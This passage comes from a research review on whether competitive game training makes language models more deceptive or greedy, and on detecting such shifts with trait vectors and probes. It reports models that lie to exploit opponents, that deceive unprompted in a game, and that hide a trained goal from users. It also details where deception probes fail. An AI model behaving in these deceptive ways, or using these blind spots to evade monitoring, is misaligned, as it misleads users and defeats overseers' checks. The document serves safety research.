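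The abstract pairs that rise with a 7.5% gain in engagement, and both figures come from the same model and method. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populism from Qwen.

Deception also rose in one case where performance barely improved. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.1% of comparisons with the original model's, yet misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. With counts this low, another training run could easily give a different result. El and Zou averaged three rounds of judging, but this gives little evidence of how much training runs vary.

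El and Zou's examples look more like embellishment than scheming. A pitch for a watch case says it is made of silicone, but the product description doesn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gives the death toll as 80, when the article says at least 78. A direction for exaggeration or making things up might respond to this kind of change sooner than one for deception. El and Zou tested the models only on the tasks they had trained on, so it is unknown whether the habit spread to other tasks.

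A reward can also push a model toward honesty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that models sometimes deceive in negotiations without being told to, and that reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for deception makes them deceive less. Telling the models to be truthful didn't work consistently.

### Greed without lying

A model can learn to exploit others without deceiving them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on games in which both players do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to exploit the other. The simplest was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

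The models played against copies of themselves, and each side's GRPO reward was its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started more cooperative than a purely greedy player and drifted toward defection. In the other two games, they also ended up greedy, so they earned less than they could have by cooperating.

One of these games, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. Each player privately learns whether it holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins it wants. The players do best over time by being honest about their hands and letting the player with the winning hand take all the coins. After training, the models still told the truth about their hands, but then asked for every coin.

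Qwen2.5-7B learned to lie when Piche and colleagues trained it against a different opponent, a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. After about 150 steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by misstating which hand was stronger, and GPT-5 nano accepted the misleading proposals. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, but it suggests that a model is more likely to learn to lie when its opponent accepts the lies.

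Standard training reinforces an action according to the player's own advantage. Piche and colleagues also tried an algorithm called Advantage Alignment, which takes the partner's advantage into account:

weight = own advantage now + βγ × (partner's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

Here β sets how much the partner matters, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. For simplicity, suppose both are 1, and giving away the coins has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for its partner. If the player's past advantages add up to +1, the weight is −1 + 2 = +1, so training makes the move more likely. If they add up to −1, perhaps because the partner has been greedy, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes it less likely.

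In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then responding in kind. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more. A new model trained with ordinary GRPO against these agents learned to cooperate, because exploiting them didn't increase its reward. Rewarding both players for their combined score also produced cooperation, but greedy opponents fully exploited those models.

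In the self-play runs, an accurate deception reading could have stayed the same while the model became much greedier. A direction for altruism, like the one Sun and Zhang built, would have been a better choice. But Piche and colleagues measured greed only in the games, so it's unclear whether the models also became less generous toward users.

### Reasoning gains, and runs that teach little

Game training can also greatly improve abilities that have no obvious connection to character. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker in which bluffing can help a player win. The model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no such problems. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model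 raised the average to only 39.7%.

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so a game that rewards bluffing can produce most of the gain. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits that are useful in both games and math, such as working through a problem case by case. This habit appeared in 72% of the game transcripts they analyzed from late in training and in 71% of the math solutions. Models that had already had more training improved less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for instance, went from 23.9% to 25.9%.

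The study reports results for reasoning and game skill but not for honesty, so it can't show that the model's character stayed the same. It does show that self-play can change how a model reasons about unrelated problems, in ways its developers would want.

Other attempts at game training have not taught models much. Zhang and colleagues trained models on six hidden-role games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The results were noisy and often flat. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but finished at 0.38. They point out that the outcome of a game also depends on chance and on other players' mistakes.

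He and colleagues had more success with a win-or-lose reward. They began with imitation and compared eight attempts from the same starting position. These choices may have made the reward easier to learn from, but nobody has tested this directly.

Zhang and colleagues got clearer results when they rewarded specific skills. All five models improved with the reward described earlier for steering votes toward an innocent player, but the gains ranged from 2.1% for Qwen3-4B to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B. Models also learned to sway votes on proposed teams in Avalon. Zhang and colleagues warn that training in social influence could help an assistant coordinate a team or manipulate it.

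Win-or-lose rewards generally gave poor results, but the Assassin in Avalon improved steadily. This player can win at the end of the game by guessing who holds a particular role. As it improved, its messages became much shorter, and it often just agreed with the others and waited for the final guess. The shorter messages alone could shift a trait reading.

A measurement that shows no change after game training is informative only if the model learned to play the game. It would also help to report results separately for the roles that require deception, because a model can raise its overall win rate by getting better at the honest roles.

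### Deception with no game training

Researchers also have to measure any change against the model's behavior before training, which can already be quite deceptive. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put eight frontier models in a game where four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to a player who has it alone and less if others share it. The fourth, a death room, costs a point. One player knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anybody does.

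The informed player had no instruction to deceive. It could get the maximum score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and agreeing on who would go where, but it behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

The definition of deception is broad and includes saying nothing while others walk into the death room. Staying silent in this way was Grok's most common behavior, occurring in 69% of its runs. The two Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another player, Opus 5 in 90% of runs and Fable 5 in 82%. The game's instructions also told players to maximize their score and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret, so the figures may not reflect what these models would do in ordinary work.

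If a developer used the game to check a model before and after competitive training, a model that deceived in every run before training could become much more deceptive without the result changing.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of runs in which players deceived mainly through false statements about a room's safety or their own knowledge rose from one to 42. In nearly all of these, a player denied knowing anything when asked. As in He and colleagues' experiment, the form of deception changed as well as the amount, but here without any training.

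Casey and colleagues also steered Qwen3.6-27B along an honesty direction that other researchers had extracted. Its deception rate fell from 86% to 35% with moderate steering and to zero with the strongest. They didn't test whether readings along the direction predict which runs will be deceptive.

### Trait scores that move during a conversation

Playing a game can also change how a model answers questions about itself, even if its weights stay the same. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each score is the share of answers that match the trait, from 0 to 1. In the simplest setting, three copies of a model played one another, each with a prompt describing it as a competitive game player.

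Game training changed the models in different directions. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for believing that the ends justify the means rose by 0.19, and its score for Machiavellianism rose by 0.14. Llama 3.3 70B's score for agreeableness fell by 0.17, and its score for psychopathy rose by 0.17. Qwen2.5-72B's score for Machiavellianism fell by 0.09, and most of the significant changes in gpt-oss-120b were toward cooperation.

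The shift also depended on the other players. When one of them had instructions to win by any means, including lying, Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by 0.36, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.06 among identical players. When Chang and colleagues reminded the models of their original instructions during these games, the shift often got worse.

These shifts come from the text of the game, which is still in the model's context when it answers the questionnaire, and they disappear once a new conversation begins. Researchers who test a model right after a game could therefore mistake a passing effect of the conversation for a lasting effect of training. They can avoid this by starting a new conversation for every test and giving the same test to the model as it was before training.

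## Reading traits while a model plays a role in a game

Taking a trait reading in a new conversation keeps the game from influencing it, but researchers may also want readings from the game itself, where a model has the most reason to bluff or act greedily. These readings are harder to interpret because they can reflect the model's role as well as its character. Sun and Zhang have done the most detailed work on persona vectors in games, but they didn't train any model on the games. Their results therefore describe readings during play, not how competitive training changes them.

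### Persona vectors in six games

Besides the altruism vector described earlier, Sun and Zhang built vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B for forgiveness and for expecting others to be altruistic or forgiving. They tested the altruism vector on six games in which Qwen faces one other player:

| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give the other player, who has no say |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send the other player, who receives three times that amount and may return some |
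| Ultimatum | How to split $100, when both get nothing if the other player refuses |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if the players take more than 100 in total |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |
| Apology | How much to pay the other player after causing them to lose $100 |

For each answer, they recorded GPT-4.1-mini's rating of its altruism from 0 to 100, the projection at layer 20, and how much Qwen chose to give up.

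When Sun and Zhang told Qwen to be altruistic, both the rating and the reading rose. Steering also changed how much Qwen gave away in the Dictator Game, from $15 on average without steering to $55 when they added three times the altruism vector to its activations. Its explanations then used the word "kind" about once per answer, compared with almost never before. When they subtracted the same amount, Qwen talked much more about "utility". Stronger steering in either direction made the answers less coherent, and Qwen sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

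### Altruism and selfishness

A vector that can make a model more generous won't necessarily reveal that the model has become more selfish. Selfish instructions barely changed Qwen's altruism readings or the judge's ratings. Qwen's default selfishness may not fully explain this, because Qwen was still giving away $15 in the Dictator Game and had some room to become more selfish.

Steering away from altruism had only a weak effect. Qwen became slightly more self-interested as Sun and Zhang subtracted up to twice the vector, but when they subtracted more, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games went up. They take this as further evidence that the two traits have separate directions. The loss of coherence under strong steering could explain some of this, but it wouldn't explain why the readings didn't change under selfish instructions.

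This weakens the case for using an altruism vector to detect the kind of greed that Piche and colleagues found after self-play. The reading could stay the same while the model learned to take every coin, especially if the model wasn't very altruistic to begin with. Researchers could also build a selfishness vector by subtracting the average activation on uninstructed answers from the average on selfish ones, though Sun and Zhang didn't try this.

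### Words and choices

Sun and Zhang tested the forgiveness vector on eight scenarios drawn from five games. In one scenario, Qwen decides how much to invest with a partner who kept everything last time. Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game. But Qwen's choices became less forgiving in the trust scenarios, a game about paying to punish a cheat, and a game about choosing a partner.

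The answers in the trust scenarios suggest why. Without steering, Qwen's answers tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. With strong steering, the answers were about rebuilding confidence, language the judge rated as highly forgiving, but Qwen sent a cautious amount, around $30. The gap between ratings and payments was smaller in the Apology game, where adding five times the altruism vector tripled the judge's ratings but raised Qwen's payment by only half.

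A trait reading would probably have agreed with the judge. Steering adds c times the vector v to the activation a, which raises the undivided reading that Sun and Zhang use by a fixed amount:

(a + c × v) · v = a · v + c × ‖v‖²

The forgiveness reading in the trust scenarios would have gone up while Qwen sent less money, unless the change in wording canceled this increase. Training doesn't just add a vector, so it may not create the same mismatch between readings and decisions. Even so, anyone studying a game-trained model should record its decisions as well as its words and readings. GPT-4.1-mini also selected the answers used to compute the vectors, so the vectors may reflect its bias toward kind language.

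### Expecting selfishness from others

A player may defect because it is greedy or because it expects the other player to defect. To separate these causes, Sun and Zhang rewrote the games so that Qwen had to predict what the other player would do, such as how much money the other player would give it. Steering with the expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more often in the intended direction, than steering with the vectors for Qwen's own altruism or forgiveness. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own behavior partly separately from its expectations of others.

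Competitive training could change either one. In self-play on Werewolf, for example, a model could learn to expect deception without becoming more deceptive. Distrusting its users would still be a problem, but a different one from lying to them.

A direction whose label mentions deception may not distinguish between these cases. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied a game in which two impostors secretly kill five crewmates, who try to identify the impostors and vote them out. They tested sparse-autoencoder latents from Llama 3.3 70B. One latent, labeled as representing contexts involving deception or lying, had an AUC of 0.18 for identifying impostors, which means it was usually more active for the honest crewmates. They suggest that it may respond to analyzing deception rather than practicing it. If game training made a model better at catching liars, such a latent could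 become more active even if the model had not become more deceptive.

### Role or trait

If a model has a high deception reading while playing a werewolf, training may have made it more deceptive. But the reading may only reflect the model's understanding of its role, and an honest assistant playing a werewolf would need that understanding too.

The *Among Us* experiments show how closely a probe's reading can follow a player's role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on honest and dishonest examples from outside the game, then applied them to Phi-4's activations on game transcripts. The target label was deception, which nearly coincided with being an impostor. The AUC was 0.98 on speeches alone. Across all actions, most of which aren't speeches, it was 0.65 when the input was only the action and 0.95 when it included the player's reasoning. It reached 1.00 with the full prompt,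 which states the player's role.

All these readings come from one set of weights, so the gap between impostors and crewmates can't be a difference in Phi-4's character. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might be detecting words associated with each role. The probes also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". One honesty latent in Llama separated the roles with an AUC of 0.97, but steering with the top latents didn't make impostors more honest. They either behaved as before or started to hallucinate.

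Comparing the same role before and after training would be more informative. If a model's trait readings as a werewolf rise after training, the role alone can't explain the increase. Greater skill still could, since a more skilled player better understands what a werewolf needs to do.

Another approach is to prevent a probe from using the role as a shortcut. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. One part pairs each kind of instruction, to lie or to tell the truth, with both honest and dishonest answers, so the instruction doesn't predict whether the answer is honest. The examples from Among Us and Werewolf similarly pair each role with both true and false statements. A probe trained on such data should respond less to whether the player is a werewolf and more to whether its statement is false.

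However, they target statements the model believes to be false, and deliberately leave out statements that are true but misleading. Calling an innocent player's behavior suspicious may not count as a falsehood. Even a perfect falsehood detector would respond to lies that are just part of the role.

### What counts as deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field doesn't yet have enough of these examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

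Smith and colleagues describe role-play as one of the main difficulties in telling whether a model is being deceptive. In an example from MASK, a test of model honesty, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but described its posture and facial expression as if writing a story. Across the MASK prompts, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues compare this with an actor saying false things to an audience that knows they are fictional. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but it's unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

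Examples of knowing falsehoods are easier to collect than examples of deception, but it is still unclear how to label what a model says when it knowingly plays a character. One could count everything it says as false, including the character's true statements, or treat fiction as neither true nor false. A detector's measured accuracy would depend on that choice.

Bluffing in a game may be less ambiguous than acting in a story, because the other players don't know the truth. Smith and colleagues use a bluffing poker player as an example of the most sophisticated kind of deception, since the player acts on a belief about how the opponent will react. A stick insect, by contrast, misleads predators only through the shape of its body. To tell whether a model's deception is closer to the poker player's or the insect's, they recommend changing what its target appears to believe and checking whether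 the model's behavior changes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses experiments with a guessing game and simulated stock trading to show that behavior can look deceptive without the mechanism people would assume.

Confirming that a werewolf's bluffs are strategic would make the game transcripts better tests for a deception detector, but it wouldn't show that training had changed the model's character.

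### The same trait in another persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while a model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, extracts them again after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and finds that the model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well steering and probes worked.

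A trait vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore measure the trait poorly when the model plays a werewolf, and the readings could be too high or too low. Changing the prompt is enough to cause this problem, which resembles the effect of a direction rotating during training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that measures how far a model is from its default assistant persona. Readings along this direction could help researchers judge when their other vectors are likely to be unreliable.

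Some directions depend less on the persona and can remain useful when it changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also from ICML, reports a vector in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which tasks the model prefers, even as those preferences shift across prompts and situations. However, a preference between tasks is not a character trait.

For deception, *Rift* (2026) gives a more direct reason for optimism. Its probes transferred between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game, even when the training and test examples came from different families of models, with an average AUC of 0.82. Deception in a game and deception elsewhere may therefore produce partly similar activations. This makes it more plausible that a deception vector could detect a change after game training, but it also means the vector would respond to ordinary bluffing during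 the game.

The way researchers get a model to lie also affects the direction they find. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two kinds of lies overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. The standard persona-vector recipe uses instructed answers. A werewolf's lies fall somewhere between the two kinds, since the rules require it to avoid detection but let it choose when to lie.

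### Types of lie

*AgentDecept* (2026) divides deception into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (withholding something important) and equivocation (misleading someone through vague or evasive language). *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly divides it into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which includes true statements framed in a misleading way. The partial lies that became more common after He and colleagues' game training include both concealment and equivocation, so a direction built from fabrications might not detect them.

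Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested how well detectors transfer between kinds of lie. They trained probes on activations from Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, using examples of fabrication, and then applied the probes to four other sets of lies. These are the AUCs for their basic linear probe at two depths in the model:

| Lie in the test set | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through |
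|---|---|---|
| Claiming an identity or property it doesn't have, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUC of 0.14 is much worse than guessing, because a lie received a lower deception score than an honest answer about 86% of the time. A probe trained on examples from the same test set, with a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive, reached at least 0.94, so the information needed to detect these lies was available. Moustafa and colleagues think the model's internal representation of these denials is opposite to that of a direct fabrication. The gap between their synthetic training examples and the test prompts probably contributed too.

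The two kinds of denial are the closest to concealment, because the model is hiding something it knows. But they are still false statements, so the experiment doesn't test a model that leaves out an important fact. It doesn't test equivocation either.

Moustafa and colleagues then trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. At both depths, the probe trained on omissions was the best at detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, which gives some support for a separate concealment direction. But no type of training example was best on every test set, and a mixture of all three wasn't the best on any of them. They used only 1,000 of these examples and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact rankings may not hold up. The results still suggest that one deception direction built from a broad mixture of lies isn't a safe solution.

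Luikham tested probes on actual omissions as well as fabrications. Probes trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies identified 93% and 77%. With this more suitable training data, omissions were harder to recognize than fabrications. The best probe trained on instructed lies still reached 89% accuracy when it only had to separate deceptive answers from honest ones. These results come from one model, and another language model labeled the spontaneous answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly reports a detector that was nearly perfect on instructed deception but much worse on spontaneous deception, including omission and selective framing.

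Researchers who use separate vectors for fabrication, omission and misleading framing should therefore first test each one on uninstructed examples.

### Readings on ordinary requests

Researchers can avoid much of the role problem by taking readings outside the game. If they give the model a recipe request or a coding question in a new conversation, there are no werewolf instructions or bluffs to affect its activations. The model is also likely to be in its default assistant persona, which the vectors were designed for. If game training led the model to keep playing a werewolf in these conversations, the reading might rise. This wouldn't be a false alarm, because a role that a model plays everywhere is part of its character in the sense used here.

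The remaining difficulty is that some traits appear only in certain contexts. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to steer some users toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny having this goal. It did so only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. It behaved like the original model with users on the free tier.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When the model denied the same goal to free-tier users, the probe flagged only 2%, no higher than its false-alarm rate. They suggest that the free-tier persona might not "believe" it has the goal, and warn that probes may miss a malicious persona that isn't active when researchers take the reading. The free-tier readings were still somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.75, but an alarm set to avoid false positives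 would have missed the problem.

Game training might similarly produce a trait that appears only in contests. Researchers could bring it out with a negotiation or sales task, but these prompts give the model an interest to defend and often a character to play, so a higher deception reading could again reflect the role.

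## How to test a game-trained model for an early internal shift

No published study appears to have tracked both trait readings and behavior across the checkpoints of a game-trained model. Sun and Zhang didn't train a model on games, He and colleagues didn't take trait readings, and Wu and Tang trained models without an opponent.

The design below is a proposal that combines methods from these and other studies. Nobody seems to have tried the combination, but He and colleagues recommend something close to it. They say that anyone using this kind of training outside research should monitor how deceptive behavior shifts both in and out of games.

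### Training runs and comparison runs

The training setup from He and colleagues is a good starting point because it changed how the model behaved outside the games. In their main setup, the model in training plays one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model play its teammates, and Gemma plays the other side. All 12 runs with this arrangement finished normally. Self-play collapsed near update 90, when the model began writing until it hit the token limit, and restarting the run didn't help. A trait reading on such text would mean very little, so a first test should probably avoid self-play.

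Almost any long training run moves a model's activations. The game runs therefore need comparison runs with the same number of updates:

- Solo tasks, such as math problems, show how far the readings move under reinforcement learning when there are no other players.
- Cooperative games, in which the players talk as much as in Werewolf but share one score, show the effect of group conversation without anyone to beat.
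- Werewolf with shuffled rewards shows the effect of playing without the effect of winning. The algorithm hands out each group's eight results at random, so over many games it doesn't favor the moves that win.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used a control much like the shuffled games. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. This model did significantly better on 7 of 10 representative tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. They then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and it didn't improve significantly on any of the 10. The improvement therefore came from the reward, not the conversations. Without a control like this,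 a shift after Werewolf could be due to the reward for winning or just to thousands of pages of accusations.

### Choosing directions before training

Researchers should choose the directions, the layer and the alarm thresholds before the first game. If they choose after seeing the results, they could easily pick a direction that moved early by chance.

A single deception direction could miss a switch from one form of deception to another. It would be reasonable to use separate directions for fabrication, concealment, misleading accusations and exploiting a cooperative partner, plus one for expecting others to lie. Each direction should pass checks on steering and on uninstructed examples.

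The test also needs directions for qualities unrelated to character, such as formality and verbosity, because changes in how the model writes could shift a character reading. For example, the share of speeches by He and colleagues' model that nearly copied an earlier one rose from 19% to 52% by update 120, then fell to 24% by update 240. Majority-side players echoed their teammates to line up votes, and hidden players echoed their opponents to blend in. A concealment reading taken on those speeches might have risen and fallen with the copying.

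Differences in answer length can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.

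They also looked for an internal sign of misalignment that earlier researchers had reported, a sudden turn in the direction the weights were moving during training. It appeared around step 200 in the first round of training but not in the later ones. This is a good reason not to trust an internal signal that has appeared in only one run, though it isn't direct evidence against trait directions, because the signal came from the weights.

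Researchers who also want readings from inside the games could build a direction from the Werewolf transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled, which contain 1,673 true and 1,673 false statements from each side. That team produced the villagers' false statements by replaying villagers' turns with an instruction to assert something specific and untrue.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

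1. Save a checkpoint every ten updates, and a few more within the first ten. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also sampled more densely early in training, when they expected traits to emerge. Early checkpoints matter even more if training updates all of a model's weights. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models in this way, the overall shift in the trait readings had leveled off by step 10.
2. Give each checkpoint a few hundred ordinary requests, each in a new conversation and none about games, so that a werewolf's role can't affect the reading. Nghiem and colleagues' 115 prompts covered technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics without mentioning any of the traits. A separate set of negotiation and sales prompts could look for traits that appear only in contests.
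3. Have every checkpoint read the same fixed text, made up of these prompts and the original model's answers to them. Since the words never change, any change in the reading comes from the weights.
4. Let each checkpoint write its own answers, and take readings on them with both that checkpoint and the original model, to separate text-driven from weight-driven shifts.
5. Extract the directions again from the checkpoint, using the same layer and the same examples, and record their cosine similarity with the originals. If it is low, report readings along both the old and the new directions.
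6. Run the behavioral tests on the same checkpoint.

Researchers must keep the readings out of the reward throughout. They should also avoid combining the readings into one measure of how far the model has moved. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of change in their seven readings, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

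Researchers should also take baseline readings both before and just after the imitation stage, because imitation alone made He and colleagues' model falsify less often.

### How many prompts

The student project on sycophancy gives a rough idea of how many prompts a reading needs. In its first run with a penalty on judged sycophancy, the average projection rose by 0.292 over 200 prompts, with a t-statistic of 3.59. A t-statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Rearranging gives the standard deviation:

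standard deviation = 0.292 × √200 ÷ 3.59 ≈ 1.15

The change on a single prompt therefore varied by about four times the average change. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.22, about the size of the shift in the project's second run, at the usual 5% significance level:

prompts needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.15 ÷ 0.22)² ≈ 210

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An early shift would presumably be smaller than the final one, so detecting it would require more prompts. Detecting a shift a quarter as large requires 16 times as many, or about 3,400.

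These figures apply only if both models respond to the same prompts, so that each prompt serves as its own baseline. If the two models had different prompts, the relevant standard deviation would be the full spread between answers (2.22 in the original model), and detecting a shift of 0.22 would take about 1,600 prompts per model.

Behavioral tests can need far more answers when the behavior is rare. If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance of missing it in *n* answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 answers. But researchers would need about 23,500 answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

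More common behaviors are easier to track. In He and colleagues' AI-LieDar conversations, partial lies rose from 27.2% after imitation to 39.1% at update 180. About 240 conversations per checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, but detecting the first quarter of it would take about 3,600. A judge has to score each full conversation, whereas an internal reading on fixed text requires only one pass through the model. Researchers might therefore detect an internal shift first only because they can measure it more precisely with the same resources. Earlier detection would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show that the model's internals changed before its behavior, so researchers should report the resources each measurement used.

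### Why prompts can't replace training runs

More prompts give a more precise measurement of one trained model, but they don't show how much the result would change if someone trained the model again with a different random seed. The change can be large. He et al. ran their main recipe twice. At update 180, one model won 54.4% of its games across the three game types it hadn't trained on, and the other won 38.1%. Each figure comes from 360 games, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

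If each run uses a fresh set of prompts, the uncertainty in an average shift has two parts:

standard error² = (variance between runs ÷ runs) + (variance between prompts ÷ (runs × prompts per run))

Suppose the true shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, a made-up but plausible figure, and the standard deviation of 1.15 calculated above between prompts. One run with 200 prompts then has a standard error of 0.13. Using 20,000 prompts in that run lowers it only to 0.10. Five runs with 200 prompts each lower it to 0.06, with a twentieth as many prompts in total.

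Five runs of each kind also allow a simple comparison. If game training had no effect, the chance that every game run would shift more than every comparison run is 1 in 252. With three runs of each kind, it is 1 in 20. Using five makes it possible to test several directions. Even with ten directions, the chance that at least one would completely separate the two groups by luck is at most 4%.

### Measuring lead time

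Lead time is the number of training updates by which the internal alarm precedes the behavioral alarm. To match the false-alarm rates, researchers should set both thresholds so that each alarm goes off in the same share of harmless comparison runs, such as one in 20. They should then count false alarms on comparison runs they didn't use to set the thresholds.

The false-alarm rate has to match per run, not just per checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues' detector gave false alarms on 2.0% of safe checkpoints. If a run has 24 checkpoints and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 38% of harmless runs would have at least one. Neighboring checkpoints are similar, so the real figure would be lower, though probably still well above 2%. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce it further but delay the warning.

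Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless training runs. Ten such runs with no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. Short runs on solo tasks take the least compute to add, but they can't fully replace comparison runs on games, which may shift the readings more than solo tasks do.

Even with matched rates, a weak behavioral test makes almost any internal reading look early. Suppose a game-trained model starts making up sources, which the original never did, and the rate climbs steadily from zero to 1% of answers over 200 updates. A test with 300 answers per checkpoint first has a 95% chance of catching this at a single checkpoint at update 200. A test with 3,000 answers reaches that chance at update 20, when the rate is 0.1%. An internal alarm at update 100 would be 100 updates earlier than the small test and 80 updates later than the large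 one.

A large test can also be weak if it measures the wrong thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, so a model's result on one test is a poor predictor of its result on another. The internal readings should therefore be compared with a set of behavioral tests, including some close to the training, such as AI-LieDar and negotiations with a private interest at stake. The false-alarm rate should apply to the whole set of tests, as it does to the whole set of directions.

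### What the results would mean

The best evidence for early detection would be if, in most of the game runs, a concealment or exploitation reading on fixed text crossed its threshold at least two checkpoints before any behavioral test did. Behavior would then have to get worse in those same runs. The formality and verbosity readings should stay roughly flat, and the trait reading should stay below its threshold in the comparison runs. The evidence would be stronger if the result held for a second model or game with the thresholds unchanged.

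If the internal alarm usually went off no earlier than the behavioral tests detected a shift, that would count against early detection, even if the internal reading followed behavior closely. A flat reading while the model became more evasive would be worse, because it would give false reassurance.

Researchers should count a rise as a false alarm if no change in behavior ever follows it. Before doing so, they should test the model with prompts that resemble the games, in case the bad behavior appears only in response to such prompts.

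The readings might also reflect only a change of style. If so, the concealment reading would rise on the model's own answers but not on fixed text, and verbosity or formality would change with it. The rise would mostly disappear when researchers compared answers of similar length and tone. A similar rise after cooperative games would also suggest a change of style, since those games too teach a model to talk like a player.

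If behavior didn't change in any of the runs, the experiment could measure false alarms but not lead time. Based on He and colleagues' results, a change in evasiveness is more likely than a change in openly malicious behavior.

### How developers use internal readings now

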